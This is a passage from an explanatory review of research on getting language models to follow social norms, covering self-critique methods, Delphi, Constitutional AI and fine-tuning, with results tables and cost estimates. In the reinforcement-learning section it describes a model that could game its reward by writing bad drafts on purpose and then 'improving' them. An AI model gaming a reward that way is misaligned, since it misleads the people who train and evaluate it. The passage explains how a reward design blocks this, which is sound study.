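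GPT-4o-mini flagged 75.8 per cent of the offensive translations and accepted 97.8 per cent of the harmless ones. It flagged 77.0 per cent of answers that needlessly assumed a worker's gender and accepted 94.3 per cent of the unproblematic ones. For political slant, it flagged every slanted answer and accepted 87.7 per cent of the unproblematic ones. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, was hardly better than chance at detecting toxicity and gender bias. Gemini 1.5 Flash performed between the two, and it generated justifications for some of its biased answers, for instance that it was reasonable to call a flight attendant "she".

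The study's title claims more than the experiments tested. Liu and colleagues measured whether the models could pick out bad answers, and counted each flagged answer as a problem removed. This is reasonable for a translation that the model should have refused, but a user who needs a message for Maya still needs a better one after the curt one is flagged. The results are still good evidence that some models can judge finished text.

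Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models needed to see their own answers by asking them to screen the French sentences without the translations. GPT-4o-mini caught as many offensive sentences as before but let through only 82.9 per cent of the harmless ones, so seeing its translations mainly helped it avoid false alarms. Gemini did better without seeing its translations.

The wording of the request for reflection made a large difference. Across seven versions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the toxicity test ranged from 63.1 to 86.8 per cent, and the best wording for one model could be the worst for another. Ganguli and colleagues had also warned that small changes to a prompt can change the results, though they hadn't tested this systematically. A deployer can change a prompt in minutes, but testing whether the new version works takes longer.

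Liu and colleagues found little or no benefit from reflection on medical and mathematical questions. On maths problems, the models that changed many wrong answers also changed many right ones. The researchers suspect that reflection helps most when a model has to do two things at once, because translating a sentence, for example, can interfere with checking whether it is offensive. If they are right, the wedding request is a good candidate for reflection, because the model has to tell Maya that the guest isn't coming and could do so without being polite.

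### Looking at both sides of a quarrel

*SocialGaze* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on questions closer to wedding etiquette than to stereotypes or toxic sentences. It used about 1,500 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only posts on which more than 70 per cent of the forum's judgements agreed. With an ordinary prompt, the model read the story and gave a verdict with a short reason. With SocialGaze, it summarised the story, listed what the narrator had done and then what the other people had done, and only then gave its verdict.

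In one post, a 19-year-old father was vomiting blood and walking to hospital with his two small children when an elderly man in a wheelchair asked him for a push across the street. The father said no. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 blamed him and called his behaviour selfish. After listing what each person had done, it found him not at fault, as the forum had.

The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Each F1 score combines recall (how many of the cases with that verdict the model identifies) and precision (how often the model is right when it gives that verdict). GPT-3.5 improved from 51.8 to 63.0. Two smaller models gained about 5 and 6 points, and a third gained less than one. A model that labeled every narrator blameless would score 45.7.

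With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 was also much harsher than the forum, blaming the narrator in 50.8 per cent of posts compared with the forum's 15.9 per cent. With SocialGaze, it blamed the narrator in 24.0 per cent.

Most of the improvement seems to come from this increase in leniency, because the average recall for the two verdicts rose only from 64.9 to 65.8. The published figures imply that with the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 caught roughly 76 per cent of the narrators whom the forum blamed and wrongly blamed 46 per cent of the rest. With SocialGaze, it caught about 51 per cent and wrongly blamed 19 per cent. Its verdicts therefore agreed with the forum's more often overall, since most narrators there aren't at fault. But it would be a poor choice for checking a message to Maya, because it missed about half of the narrators whom the forum blamed.

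SocialGaze didn't remove the models' biases either. Vijjini and colleagues swapped the genders in about 300 stories of conflict between partners of different genders. With SocialGaze, GPT-3.5 blamed 27.9 per cent of male narrators and 20.2 per cent of female narrators in the same stories. The forum's verdicts may also lean American, like other data from Reddit.

All of this evidence comes from old models and concerns only how they judge behaviour. SocialGaze shows that a model can reach different verdicts on everyday behaviour when it has to set out both sides first. Vijjini and colleagues didn't test whether it would then write a kinder message.

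### Reflect, step by step

In January 2026, Bell and colleagues combined a written list of norms with draft review in a procedure called Reflect. The deployer supplies the list, called a constitution, and a single model does the rest.

The model first answers the user's request with the whole constitution in its system prompt. It then receives its draft back and rates it against each principle, from 1 (doesn't conform at all) to 5 (conforms fully). Write s₁, s₂, … sₙ for its ratings on n principles. The rule for what happens next is:

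revise the draft if min(s₁, s₂, … sₙ) < 3

Otherwise, the user gets the draft unchanged. Because the rule uses the lowest rating, a single failure sends the draft back for revision. A draft with eleven 5s and one 1 is revised despite its excellent average of 4.67.

If a revision is needed, the model reasons about the low-rated principles, writes a critique and then writes a new answer, all in one pass. The critique comes first so that it is in the model's input and can influence the wording of the new answer, since a critique written afterwards could only justify that answer. A deployer can repeat the cycle, but Bell and colleagues ran it once in all their main tests.

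In the worked example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect the family. The draft answer lists licensed dealers, sporting goods shops and gun shows, mentions that laws vary, and suggests asking the police or a dealer for advice. The constitution has four principles, and the model rates the draft as follows.

| Principle | Rating of the draft |
|---|---|
| Consider different cultural perspectives in a balanced way | 2 |
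| Keep to the limits of an AI assistant and suggest human experts | 4 |
| Ask clarifying questions if context is missing | 3 |
| Be concise | 4 |

The lowest rating is 2, which is below 3, so the model revises its draft. It criticizes the draft for ignoring how differently communities see gun ownership. The new answer adds that some people associate guns with protection and tradition, while others want stricter rules. If the first rating had been 3, the ratings would have been 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the user would have received the original draft.

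The new answer still doesn't ask the user where they live, although one of the principles calls for clarifying questions. That principle got a 3, which doesn't trigger a revision. The new answer is also longer, which works against concision. Fixing an answer on one norm can make it worse on another. Madaan and colleagues saw the same with acronyms, where one quality could improve from round to round while another declined.

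For the wedding example, a deployer might list four norms: apologise, acknowledge the short notice, don't invent excuses, and keep it brief. A good model would rate "Can't make Saturday after all, have a great day!" about 1, 1, 5 and 5 on these norms. The critique would then point out that the message doesn't apologise or acknowledge the short notice, and the revision would ideally fix both while staying brief.

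### How much the violation rate fell

Bell and colleagues tested Reflect with GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral 7B on 500 requests from each of two public datasets. The constitution had twelve principles for one dataset and ten for the other. The baseline was the same model's first answer with the constitution in its prompt, so the comparison isolates what the review adds to prompting. GPT-4.1, a larger model, rated the answers, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

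| Model | Twelve principles: prompt only (%) | Twelve principles: Reflect (%) | Ten principles: prompt only (%) | Ten principles: Reflect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

The violation rate fell in all six comparisons, and Bell and colleagues found every drop statistically significant. Average ratings can hide this improvement. GPT-4.1-mini's average on the twelve principles rose only from 4.55 to 4.65, while its violations fell by more than half. This is the strongest evidence for self-critique, since a deployer with a decent prompt still has to worry about rare violations.

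Oddly, however, Mistral 7B was by far the weakest of the three models on most tasks but did best on the twelve principles with a prompt alone, while Claude Haiku 3.5 violated nearly half of them. Perhaps Claude answered briefly and ignored requests for poetry and humour, while Mistral worked in every item. Bell and colleagues suspect that their judge favours answers that explicitly mention each principle, which would raise the score of a model that answers this way.

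The rates are also per principle, and a user receives an answer that has to satisfy all twelve. If violations were independent and equally likely for every principle, the chance of at least one in an answer would be:

1 − (1 − violation rate)¹²

For GPT-4.1-mini with a prompt alone, this gives 1 − 0.923¹², or about 62 per cent. With Reflect it gives 1 − 0.9655¹², or about 34 per cent. On these assumptions, even a violation rate of 3.5 per cent would mean that about one answer in three violates at least one norm. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure would be about 82 per cent even with Reflect.

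Violations can't realistically be treated as independent, because the same answer is rated on every principle and the principles overlap. One asks for a historical parallel from outside the West, another for historical precedents and another for several cultural perspectives. A blunt two-line refusal would probably fail all of them, and when violations cluster like this, more answers have none. Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. For the same average violation rate, an answer is less likely to have no violations if a few principles are very hard than if all twelve are moderately hard.

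The average violation rate limits what share of answers can contain at least one violation. For GPT-4.1-mini with a prompt alone, that share could be anywhere from 7.7 per cent, if every bad answer broke all twelve principles, to 93 per cent, if no answer broke more than one. With Reflect, the range is 3.5 to 41 per cent. The expected number of violations per answer, which doesn't depend on how they cluster, fell from 0.93 to 0.41. A deployer would find the share of answers with no violation more useful than any of these figures.

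### What the review costs

On the twelve principles, GPT-4.1-mini used an average of 742 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per answer with a prompt alone and 3,717 with Reflect, about five times as many. The user also has to wait for the draft, the ratings and possibly a rewrite. Bell and colleagues compared Reflect with an adapted version of Self-Refine, in which the model critiques its answer against the constitution, either once or until it finds nothing more to fix.

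| Method | Tokens per answer | Violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 742 | 7.7 |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5 |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.8 |
| Adapted Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 1.4 |

One cycle of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect, so the paper's description of their violation rates as comparable seems too generous to Reflect. Each further reduction in violations takes more tokens. Reflect removes about 4.3 percentage points of violations for some 3,000 extra tokens. One cycle of Self-Refine removes another 1.6 points for 3,600 more, and the remaining cycles remove 0.4 points for 13,500. A deployer who cared most about violations could reasonably choose one cycle of Self-Refine.

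Bell and colleagues had to adapt Self-Refine because, with its original prompts, the model's feedback sometimes drifted from the constitution towards other values, such as being helpful and harmless. The model had most likely learned these values in training. A general request for feedback therefore doesn't guarantee a review against the deployer's norms, so the prompt has to include those norms at every stage.

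Reflect uses fewer tokens when the model already behaves well, because it skips the rewrite for drafts with no low ratings. Bell and colleagues also tried a constitution that covered only helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which developers already train most models to respect. With a prompt alone, GPT-4.1-mini used 159 tokens and had a violation rate of 0.27 per cent. With Reflect, it used 591 tokens and the rate fell to 0.20 per cent. One cycle of Self-Refine used 4,502 tokens, and the rate was 0.60 per cent, higher than with the prompt alone.

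Self-Refine appears to have made good answers worse by rewriting them, which the threshold in Reflect is meant to prevent, but there were too few violations to be sure. If the test again used 500 requests, there would have been 1,500 ratings, and the rates correspond to four violations with a prompt alone, three with Reflect and nine with Self-Refine. Bell and colleagues also found that in Reflect's own ratings, the model tends to report violations where the judge finds none, so it rewrites some answers unnecessarily.

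Self-critique did little harm to the model's other abilities. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on school maths problems stayed at about 95 per cent. On a general knowledge test it fell from 87.6 to 85.8 per cent, but it fell by the same amount with the constitution in the prompt and no self-critique, so the constitution caused the drop.

A deployer could instead spend the money on a better model. With a prompt alone, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.85 out of 5 on the twelve principles, higher than GPT-4.1-mini (4.65) or the still smaller GPT-4.1-nano (4.61) with Reflect. Reflect added 0.51 points for the smallest model and 0.07 for the largest. The largest model had less room to improve, and it was also the judge, so it was rating its own answers. Even so, the comparison suggests that a deployer should try a stronger model with a good prompt before paying for a weaker one to review its own answers. For high volumes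 of requests, Bell and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on the revised answers so that it no longer needs the review.

### From unusual principles to ordinary manners

The requests in these tests came from datasets for red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful or unwanted answers. In one, a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online trolling. Such a request is obviously problematic, so a model has every reason to be careful, whereas a request for a note to Maya looks harmless.

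Bell and colleagues wanted principles that the models hadn't learned in training, so they asked for poetic framing, gentle humour, postcolonial critique and attention to the next seven generations. Their test is therefore a good way to find out whether a model can follow written norms that it wouldn't follow by default. The results suggest that it can and that a review helps, which is encouraging for deployers whose customers have unfamiliar manners.

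But following such a list can differ from behaving well. In one conversation, a parent wants to motivate a child to do chores and likes the idea of a chart with an allowance. Mistral's draft suggests a checklist and gets a score of 1 because it doesn't mention a major event in American history, which the ten-principle constitution requires. The revised answer adds that families had to work together during the Great Depression. This conforms better to the constitution, but most parents would find it strange.

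Self-critique could work better or worse for everyday norms than for these principles. A model already knows a great deal about American manners, so it should notice and repair a missing apology more easily than a missing postcolonial critique. But it may include the apology in its first draft, leaving little for the review to correct. Bell and colleagues' figures for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fit the second possibility, since self-critique resulted in only one fewer violation while using nearly four times as many tokens.

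In the most direct test, researchers would take ordinary requests like the wedding message, put a short list of local norms in the prompt, and have people from the relevant community compare the first drafts with the revised ones. They would also need to include norms that matter only in certain situations, such as a rule about telephoning the bride, and check that the model doesn't bring them up where they don't apply.

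## The case for fine-tuning

Supporters of fine-tuning argue that once training has put a social norm into a model's parameters, the model can follow it without a reminder or extra computation for each answer, even in situations that no prompt writer foresaw. A prompt helps only if someone has written it, and the company that runs an assistant may not have thought to include wedding etiquette, for example.

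Some advocates of fine-tuning also think that examples teach norms better than rules do. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where norms against lying and against hurting people conflict. A rulebook that contains both norms doesn't settle which should take priority, but thousands of judgements about similar cases might. They add that whoever writes the rules has to choose the principles, whereas collecting judgements leaves more of that choice to the people who give them. They concede that researchers can't avoid all value judgements, and deciding whom to ask is one example.

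### Learning from 1.7 million judgements

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, was an early attempt to train norms into a model from examples. A user typed in a situation and got back a short judgement. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) shows how small changes in wording altered the output. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child OK, and killing one to please a child wrong. It labelled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

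The researchers started from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model with extra training on common-sense questions. They chose it because judging an action often requires knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether it's acceptable to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about live wires.

Next, they assembled 1.7 million of crowdworkers' judgements into a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Nearly 90% came from Social Chemistry 101, and most of the rest came from Moral Stories. They used templates to turn each item into a question and an answer, such as a situation followed by "it's rude".

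Finally, they fine-tuned the model to reproduce the answers. If sₙ is a situation and jₙ is the judgement a person gave, training of this kind minimises

−Σ log p_θ(jₙ | sₙ)

so the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to what people said.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 per cent of examples kept out of training. GPT-3 matched 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent, both without any examples in their prompts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training isn't enough and that developers need to teach models moral judgement explicitly.

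Their other results suggest a more modest conclusion. Putting examples in GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy to 82.8 per cent, which closed more than two-thirds of the gap without any training. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, or at most about 1,700 judgements. The remaining 99.9 per cent added about six points. A model can hardly learn everyday morality from 1,700 short judgements, so Delphi had probably learned most of the norms already and was now learning how crowdworkers label them. This is good news for a developer who can afford only a few thousand examples, but it weakens the claim that models lack a moral sense until they are fine-tuned.

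The kind of example also mattered. Training on a mixture of simple situations ("speaking") and more complex ones ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.1 per cent for simple situations alone, even though the mixture was one-seventh the size. A developer collecting cases about cancelled plans would probably get better results from a few hundred detailed ones than from thousands of variations on "cancelling is rude".

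Delphi could only output judgements, so it could have labelled the curt message to Maya but not written a better one. Other researchers used its judgements to guide behaviour. For example, a 2022 study mentioned by Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer reinforcement learning agents towards social norms in interactive stories.

### What Delphi's critics objected to

Visitors sent more than four million queries to Delphi's public demo, and many visitors tried to get bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi gave approving answers about spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but labelled spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal judgements from it. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking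 a question.

Better training data might fix errors like these. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make the more fundamental objection that averaging people's judgements can't produce a correct moral one. They compare Delphi with a contest to guess an ox's weight, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. The average guess was very close because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, but moral questions have no such answer. An average mostly reflects the majority's view, and in parts of Europe the majority is prejudiced against Roma people. People also revise their morals by arguing, which they can't do with a model that outputs "it's wrong" and gives no reasons.

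Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi's outputs as descriptive, meaning that they were predictions of what people would say, not endorsements. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reply that a system that outputs "you shouldn't" is prescriptive, whatever its makers intended. They also point out that some of the judgements aren't moral. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice. They add that it is unclear who should answer for a harmful judgement, since the crowdworkers never made it and the model can't be held responsible. For these reasons, they consider such models unsafe however accurate they are.

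The objection about averages is weaker for manners than for morals, because social norms depend on shared expectations and the wrongness of persecuting Roma people doesn't. Whether Maya's friends would find a breezy cancellation rude depends on what they expect, and asking enough of them would answer the question. But the average has to come from the right people. Talat and colleagues argue that a model trained on people's judgements can at best mimic the population that supplied them, as it was at the time. A wedding guest in Algiers would get the manners of American crowdworkers from around 2020, and the answer wouldn't indicate where those manners came from.

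In the 2025 revision, Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, and say that the crowdworkers were mostly white and educated. They also state that releasing the Norm Bank doesn't imply that its judgements are correct. They maintain their position on the soy milk problem, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms.

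One proposed remedy for shared prejudice draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics should "work from both ends". People's judgements about cases can correct a theory, and principles of justice can overrule popular judgements. Applied to a language model, this means training on examples and then adding explicit constraints. This seems sensible, but somebody has to choose the principles behind those constraints, which training on examples alone partly avoided.

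### Training a model on its own corrections

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a two-stage method in which a model uses written principles to produce the training data.

In the first stage, the developer gives a helpful model requests that are likely to provoke harmful answers. The model drafts an answer, critiques it against one of the principles and rewrites it. It can then repeat the process with another principle. The developer fine-tunes a model on only the requests and final revisions, leaving out the principles, drafts and critiques, so the model learns to give the revised kind of answer straight away.

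In the second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a preference model on those choices and use its scores to guide reinforcement learning. This AI feedback replaces human ratings of harmlessness.

To teach manners, a developer might begin the first stage with a few thousand requests for messages that cancel, decline or complain. For one of them, the model might draft "Can't make Saturday after all, have a great day!", check it against the principle "apologise when you let someone down", and write a kinder version with the missing apology. After training on many such revisions, it should apologise to Maya without being shown the principle. The developer writes a page of principles instead of collecting 1.7 million judgements, and the model learns to write messages as well as label them.

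The method has the same weakness as self-critique during use, except that the errors become permanent. If the model's critique misses that cancelling by text message offends some families, its revisions won't correct the fault, and training will reinforce it. Bell and colleagues add that Constitutional AI considers one principle at a time, while Reflect checks a draft against the whole list. A revision that fixes the apology could therefore make the message too long, and the new fault could go undetected. The original method was also aimed at harmlessness, so its success doesn't show how well it would work for etiquette.

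### Prompting and fine-tuning on 23 social tasks

*Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?* (Møller and Aiello, 2024) compares the two approaches on 23 tasks that involve social knowledge, such as detecting sarcasm, hate speech, politeness or distress. These are classification tasks, in which the model picks a label, so they measure whether it can recognise a social quality, not whether it follows norms in its own writing.

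The researchers tested six methods on two small open models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Three of the methods used only prompts. The plain prompt contained the question and a list of the labels. The enhanced prompt added GPT-4's descriptions of the labels. The third method, retrieval, also added the five most similar texts from the training data, with their labels.

The other three methods changed the model's parameters, using a memory-saving form of LoRA followed by DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning trained a separate model for each task. Instruction tuning trained one model on all the tasks together, and a variant used instructions that GPT-3.5 had reworded in many ways.

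| Method | Llama-2 7B (average accuracy, %) | Llama-3 8B (average accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.8 | 54.7 |
| Prompt with label descriptions | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| Fine-tuning on one task | 57.9 | 69.7 |
| Instruction tuning on all tasks | 35.4 | 75.0 |
| Instruction tuning with varied wording | 47.9 | 73.9 |

Fine-tuning on one task beat the enhanced prompt by about 15 points for Llama-2 and 13 for Llama-3. Møller and Aiello recommend choosing a model with more extensive pretraining, adding label descriptions to prompts, and fine-tuning on the task whenever computing resources allow. They advise training on many tasks at once only when data are plentiful, since this helped Llama-3 but made Llama-2 perform much worse than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

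The first recommendation deserves the most attention because replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 doubled the accuracy of a plain prompt and brought it within about 3 points of the fine-tuned Llama-2. A team that had spent months fine-tuning Llama-2 could have got nearly the same result by waiting for Llama-3 and prompting it. Both models are now old and were small even then, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may well differ for current models.

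The advantage of fine-tuning also varies by task. With Llama-3, it beat the enhanced prompt on 19 of the 23 tasks, but on humour detection it scored 44 per cent and the enhanced prompt scored 86. Two of the tasks concern politeness, and these are the closest to the wedding message. Compared with the plain prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 64.0 to 67.8 per cent on one and lowered it from 84.4 to 71.9 per cent on the other. All the scores on the second task are multiples of 1/32, so its test set probably had only 32 texts, and the drop would be four more mistakes. These results give little reason to expect fine-tuning to help with manners as much as it does with hate speech, where the gains were largest.

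### Fine-tuning on Reflect's answers

Bell and colleagues made the most direct comparison of prompting, self-critique and fine-tuning on written answers, training GPT-4.1-mini on the output of Reflect. They used requests from real chatbot conversations and the same twelve unusual principles as before, so the evidence concerns stated principles and not everyday norms.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce 1,664 answers that Reflect had revised. Half of the training prompts included the constitution and half didn't. DPO used 1,364 pairs, each with a first draft as the worse answer and Reflect's revision as the better one. The trained models were then tested with no constitution in the prompt.

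| Version of GPT-4.1-mini | Constitution in the prompt? | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 1.68 |
| After DPO | No | 1.70 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | No | 4.60 |
| Untrained | Yes | 4.55 |
| Untrained, with Reflect | Yes | 4.65 |

The fine-tuned model scored 4.60 without self-critique or the principles in its prompt. The untrained model scored 4.55 when it could read the principles, and slightly higher when it also critiqued its own answer. These scores are a better comparison than the 1.68 it got without the principles, when it had no way of knowing that anyone wanted poetry or Buddhist philosophy. The results are good evidence for the main claim of fine-tuning's supporters, that a model can follow a trained norm without a reminder.

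The difference of 0.05 isn't evidence that fine-tuning works better than prompting, because it is small and the two scores may not come from the same requests. The prompted scores are for 500 provocative requests from a public dataset, while Bell and colleagues don't identify the requests they used to test the trained models. They also report only average ratings for those models. A prompt alone and Reflect had similar averages, but the prompt alone left more than twice as many violations, so the fine-tuned model's average of 4.60 doesn't show how often it breaks a principle.

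The rating may also be too generous. When Bell and colleagues used the fine-tuned models inside Reflect, the final answers could be worse than those from an ordinary model. They suspect that the models had learned to mention the principles by name, which made poor answers look compliant and pass the self-evaluation. The LLM judge probably gives higher ratings to explicit mentions as well. Similarly, a model trained on considerate cancellations could learn to write "I know this is short notice" even when the party is six months away.

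This was a weak test of DPO, which seems to have failed completely. Bell and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, to twice the default for supervised fine-tuning and a tenth of the default for DPO. If the defaults were the same, the DPO updates were about 20 times smaller. DPO also had fewer updates, about 680 compared with 1,660. The gain of 0.02 suggests that the model barely changed, as we would expect with these settings.

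The choice of pairs may also have been a problem. The model wrote even the worse answer in each pair with the constitution in its prompt, so both answers probably mostly followed the principles. DPO only rewards the model for widening the gap between the two, so the model would have learned what distinguishes a good answer from a slightly better one, when it first needed to learn that the principles applied at all. A fairer test would pair each revision with an answer written without the constitution and use a higher learning rate.

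### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning has a large initial cost and then saves tokens on every answer. Suppose a deployer uses Reflect to create n training examples at c tokens each, and then stops using it. Let T be the cost of the training run, converted into tokens at the same price, and let s be the number of tokens saved per answer. The deployer breaks even after

N = (n × c + T) ÷ s answers.

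Generating 1,664 training examples with Reflect takes about 6.2 million tokens, at an average of 3,717 tokens each. If the trained model uses as many tokens per answer as the prompted model (742), it saves 2,975 tokens per answer compared with Reflect. Not counting the training run, the tokens saved would equal those used to generate the examples after about 2,080 answers, which a busy service might produce in a morning.

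Training processes another 3.7 million tokens if each example is about 742 tokens long and the model goes through the whole set three times, as in Bell and colleagues' experiment. At the same price per token, this raises the break-even point to about 3,320 answers. Providers may charge more for training or for using a fine-tuned model, and either would raise it further. Discarding examples would also raise it, and Bell and colleagues sampled 2,000 requests to get their 1,664 answers. But a deployer who already uses Reflect gets the examples as a by-product and pays only for training.

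The calculation also assumes that the deployer would otherwise pay for Reflect. Compared with a plain prompt, which scored almost as well as the fine-tuned model, training saves only the tokens in the list of norms. If the list is 250 tokens long, training breaks even after nearly 40,000 answers. A small deployer who is satisfied with a prompt therefore has little financial reason to fine-tune.

These figures depend on the norms staying the same. If the deployer revises the norms every month and starts again each time, it has to save as many tokens within the month as it used for examples and training. At 1,000 answers a month, it would use about 119 million tokens a year on examples and training to save 36 million. At 10,000 answers a month, it would save 357 million, so training would still be worthwhile. The deployer could use fewer tokens by replacing only the examples that a revision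 affects, but it would still need to retrain and test the model, and the assistant would follow the old norms until the new version was ready.

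## The case for training a model to reflect

Retraining a model whenever its norms change is costly partly because fine-tuning teaches the norms together with the skill of making an answer fit them. A developer could train only the skill, and whoever deploys the model would still write the norms in the system prompt.

Supporters of training a model to reflect think prompted self-critique is limited by the model's existing ability. A weak model may find nothing wrong with "Can't make Saturday after all, have a great day!" even when its prompt asks for an apology. Reinforcement learning has improved models' reasoning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a message is friendly, so Bell and colleagues had a judge compare the trained model's answers with each other and with the untrained model's. Their evidence concerns stated principles,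 a few of which are about manners.

### How Reflect-Reasoning trains a model

Bell and colleagues applied their method, Reflect-Reasoning, to three small open models (Olmo-3-7B, Tulu-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and two with about four times as many parameters (Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen-3.8-27B). They took 157 principles from two collections of what people want from AI, and used 125 for training, 16 for validation and 16 for testing. Most are general, such as being truthful or not bullying anyone, and one is to show good manners in every scenario. The training requests included attempts to provoke harmful answers, opening messages on controversial subjects and factual questions.

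The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the format. For each request, a program picks 8 to 15 principles at random, and the model writes a draft with those principles in its prompt. GPT-4.1, a larger model, then decides whether to keep or revise the draft. If it revises, it writes a critique and a new answer. The researchers join these pieces into one text, with a label around each part, and train the small model to produce the whole text by itself. They discard some examples in which GPT-4.1 kept the draft, so that two-thirds of those remaining contain a revision. After this stage, the model can draft, assess and revise in a single pass.

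Drawing the principles at random makes it difficult for the model to memorise which answer belongs to which list, because the 125 training principles can form more than a trillion sets of eight. Each principle also appears in only about one prompt in eleven, so a model that always followed it would usually earn no reward for doing so. But many of the principles require similar behaviour, and a model that had simply become more polite, honest and cautious would satisfy most of the lists without reading them closely.

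The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, which improves the quality of the reflection. The model writes four complete texts for each request, and each text receives a reward:

reward = 0.2 × (format + draft + revision + both + rank) − 0.1 × length

| Term | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the text has the right parts | 0 to 1 |
| Draft | The model's draft compared with the untrained model's answer | 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss |
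| Revision | The revised answer compared with the model's own draft | 1 for a win, 0 for a tie or no revision, −0.3 for a loss |
| Both | Whether the text wins both comparisons | 2 if it does, otherwise 0 |
| Rank | The final answer's place among the four | 1 for the best, down to −1 for the worst |
| Length | How far the text exceeds 512 tokens | 0 to 1 |

Training needs both comparisons. If it rewarded only revisions that beat the draft, the model could write bad drafts on purpose. It might draft "Not coming" for Maya, replace it with an ordinary message and earn the full point for an improvement. The comparison with the untrained model removes this advantage, because "Not coming" would lose that comparison and the model would lose a point. If training rewarded only good drafts, the model would have no reason to critique them. The bonus for winning both comparisons favours a model that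 writes a better draft and then improves it further.

The reward also encourages frequent revision. A failed revision lowers the reward by 0.3 and a successful one raises it by 1. On that term alone, and ignoring ties, revising increases the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 23 per cent chance of success (0.3 ÷ 1.3). The trained models revised 91 to 100 per cent of their drafts in testing. That may suit provocative requests, but it could waste a lot of computation on messages that were already fine.

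The length penalty is mild. It subtracts at most 0.1, half of what winning one comparison adds, so a longer answer can still earn a higher reward if the extra text leads the judge to prefer it. On the test principles, the trained models' average output ranged from 807 tokens for Tulu to 2,781 for Qwen, well above the 512 tokens allowed before the penalty applies.

### Results on unfamiliar principles

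On the 16 held-out principles, the trained models won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons with untrained models that had the same principles in their system prompt. They won 66.8 to 86.9 per cent against prompted reflection, in which the untrained model follows a version of the Reflect procedure. A tie counts as half a win in these figures.

However, the held-out principles were similar to the training principles. The held-out ones include being reliable and honest, avoiding discriminatory language, and being friendly, while the training ones include being honest and factual, avoiding hate speech, and being courteous. The professional principles in finance and medicine are a harder test because the models hadn't trained on those principles or that kind of request.

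| Model | Finance: win rate over system prompt (%) | Finance: over prompted reflection (%) | Medicine: over system prompt (%) | Medicine: over prompted reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 84.2 | 76.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 73.2 | 71.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.7 | 57.2 | 82.9 | 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 59.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 82.4 | 80.2 | 90.5 | 85.7 |

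The trained models were still ahead in every comparison, but Mistral's 51.5 per cent in finance against a system prompt is indistinguishable from a draw. The gains held up better in medicine than in finance, perhaps because the medical list has nine broad principles, such as compassion and honesty, while the finance list has 22, including record-keeping and referral fees.

Many of the answers in these two fields were refusals, because the requests were designed to provoke unprofessional conduct. The trained models refused about as often as the untrained ones but explained their refusals better. In finance, 97 per cent of their refusals offered an alternative that fitted the principles, compared with 71 per cent for a system prompt and 76 per cent for prompted reflection. Part of the trained models' advantage may therefore come from writing better refusals, which is useful but quite different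 from writing a considerate message when there is no reason to refuse.

Results on legal principles were much worse. The trained Qwen won 12.0 per cent of comparisons with prompted reflection when the list had 12 principles, and 47.3 per cent with the full list of 53. Bell and colleagues have some reason to doubt the judge on law, since human annotators preferred the trained models' answers in the legal comparisons they saw. But the annotators don't appear to have rated Qwen's answers, so its heavy loss still needs an explanation.

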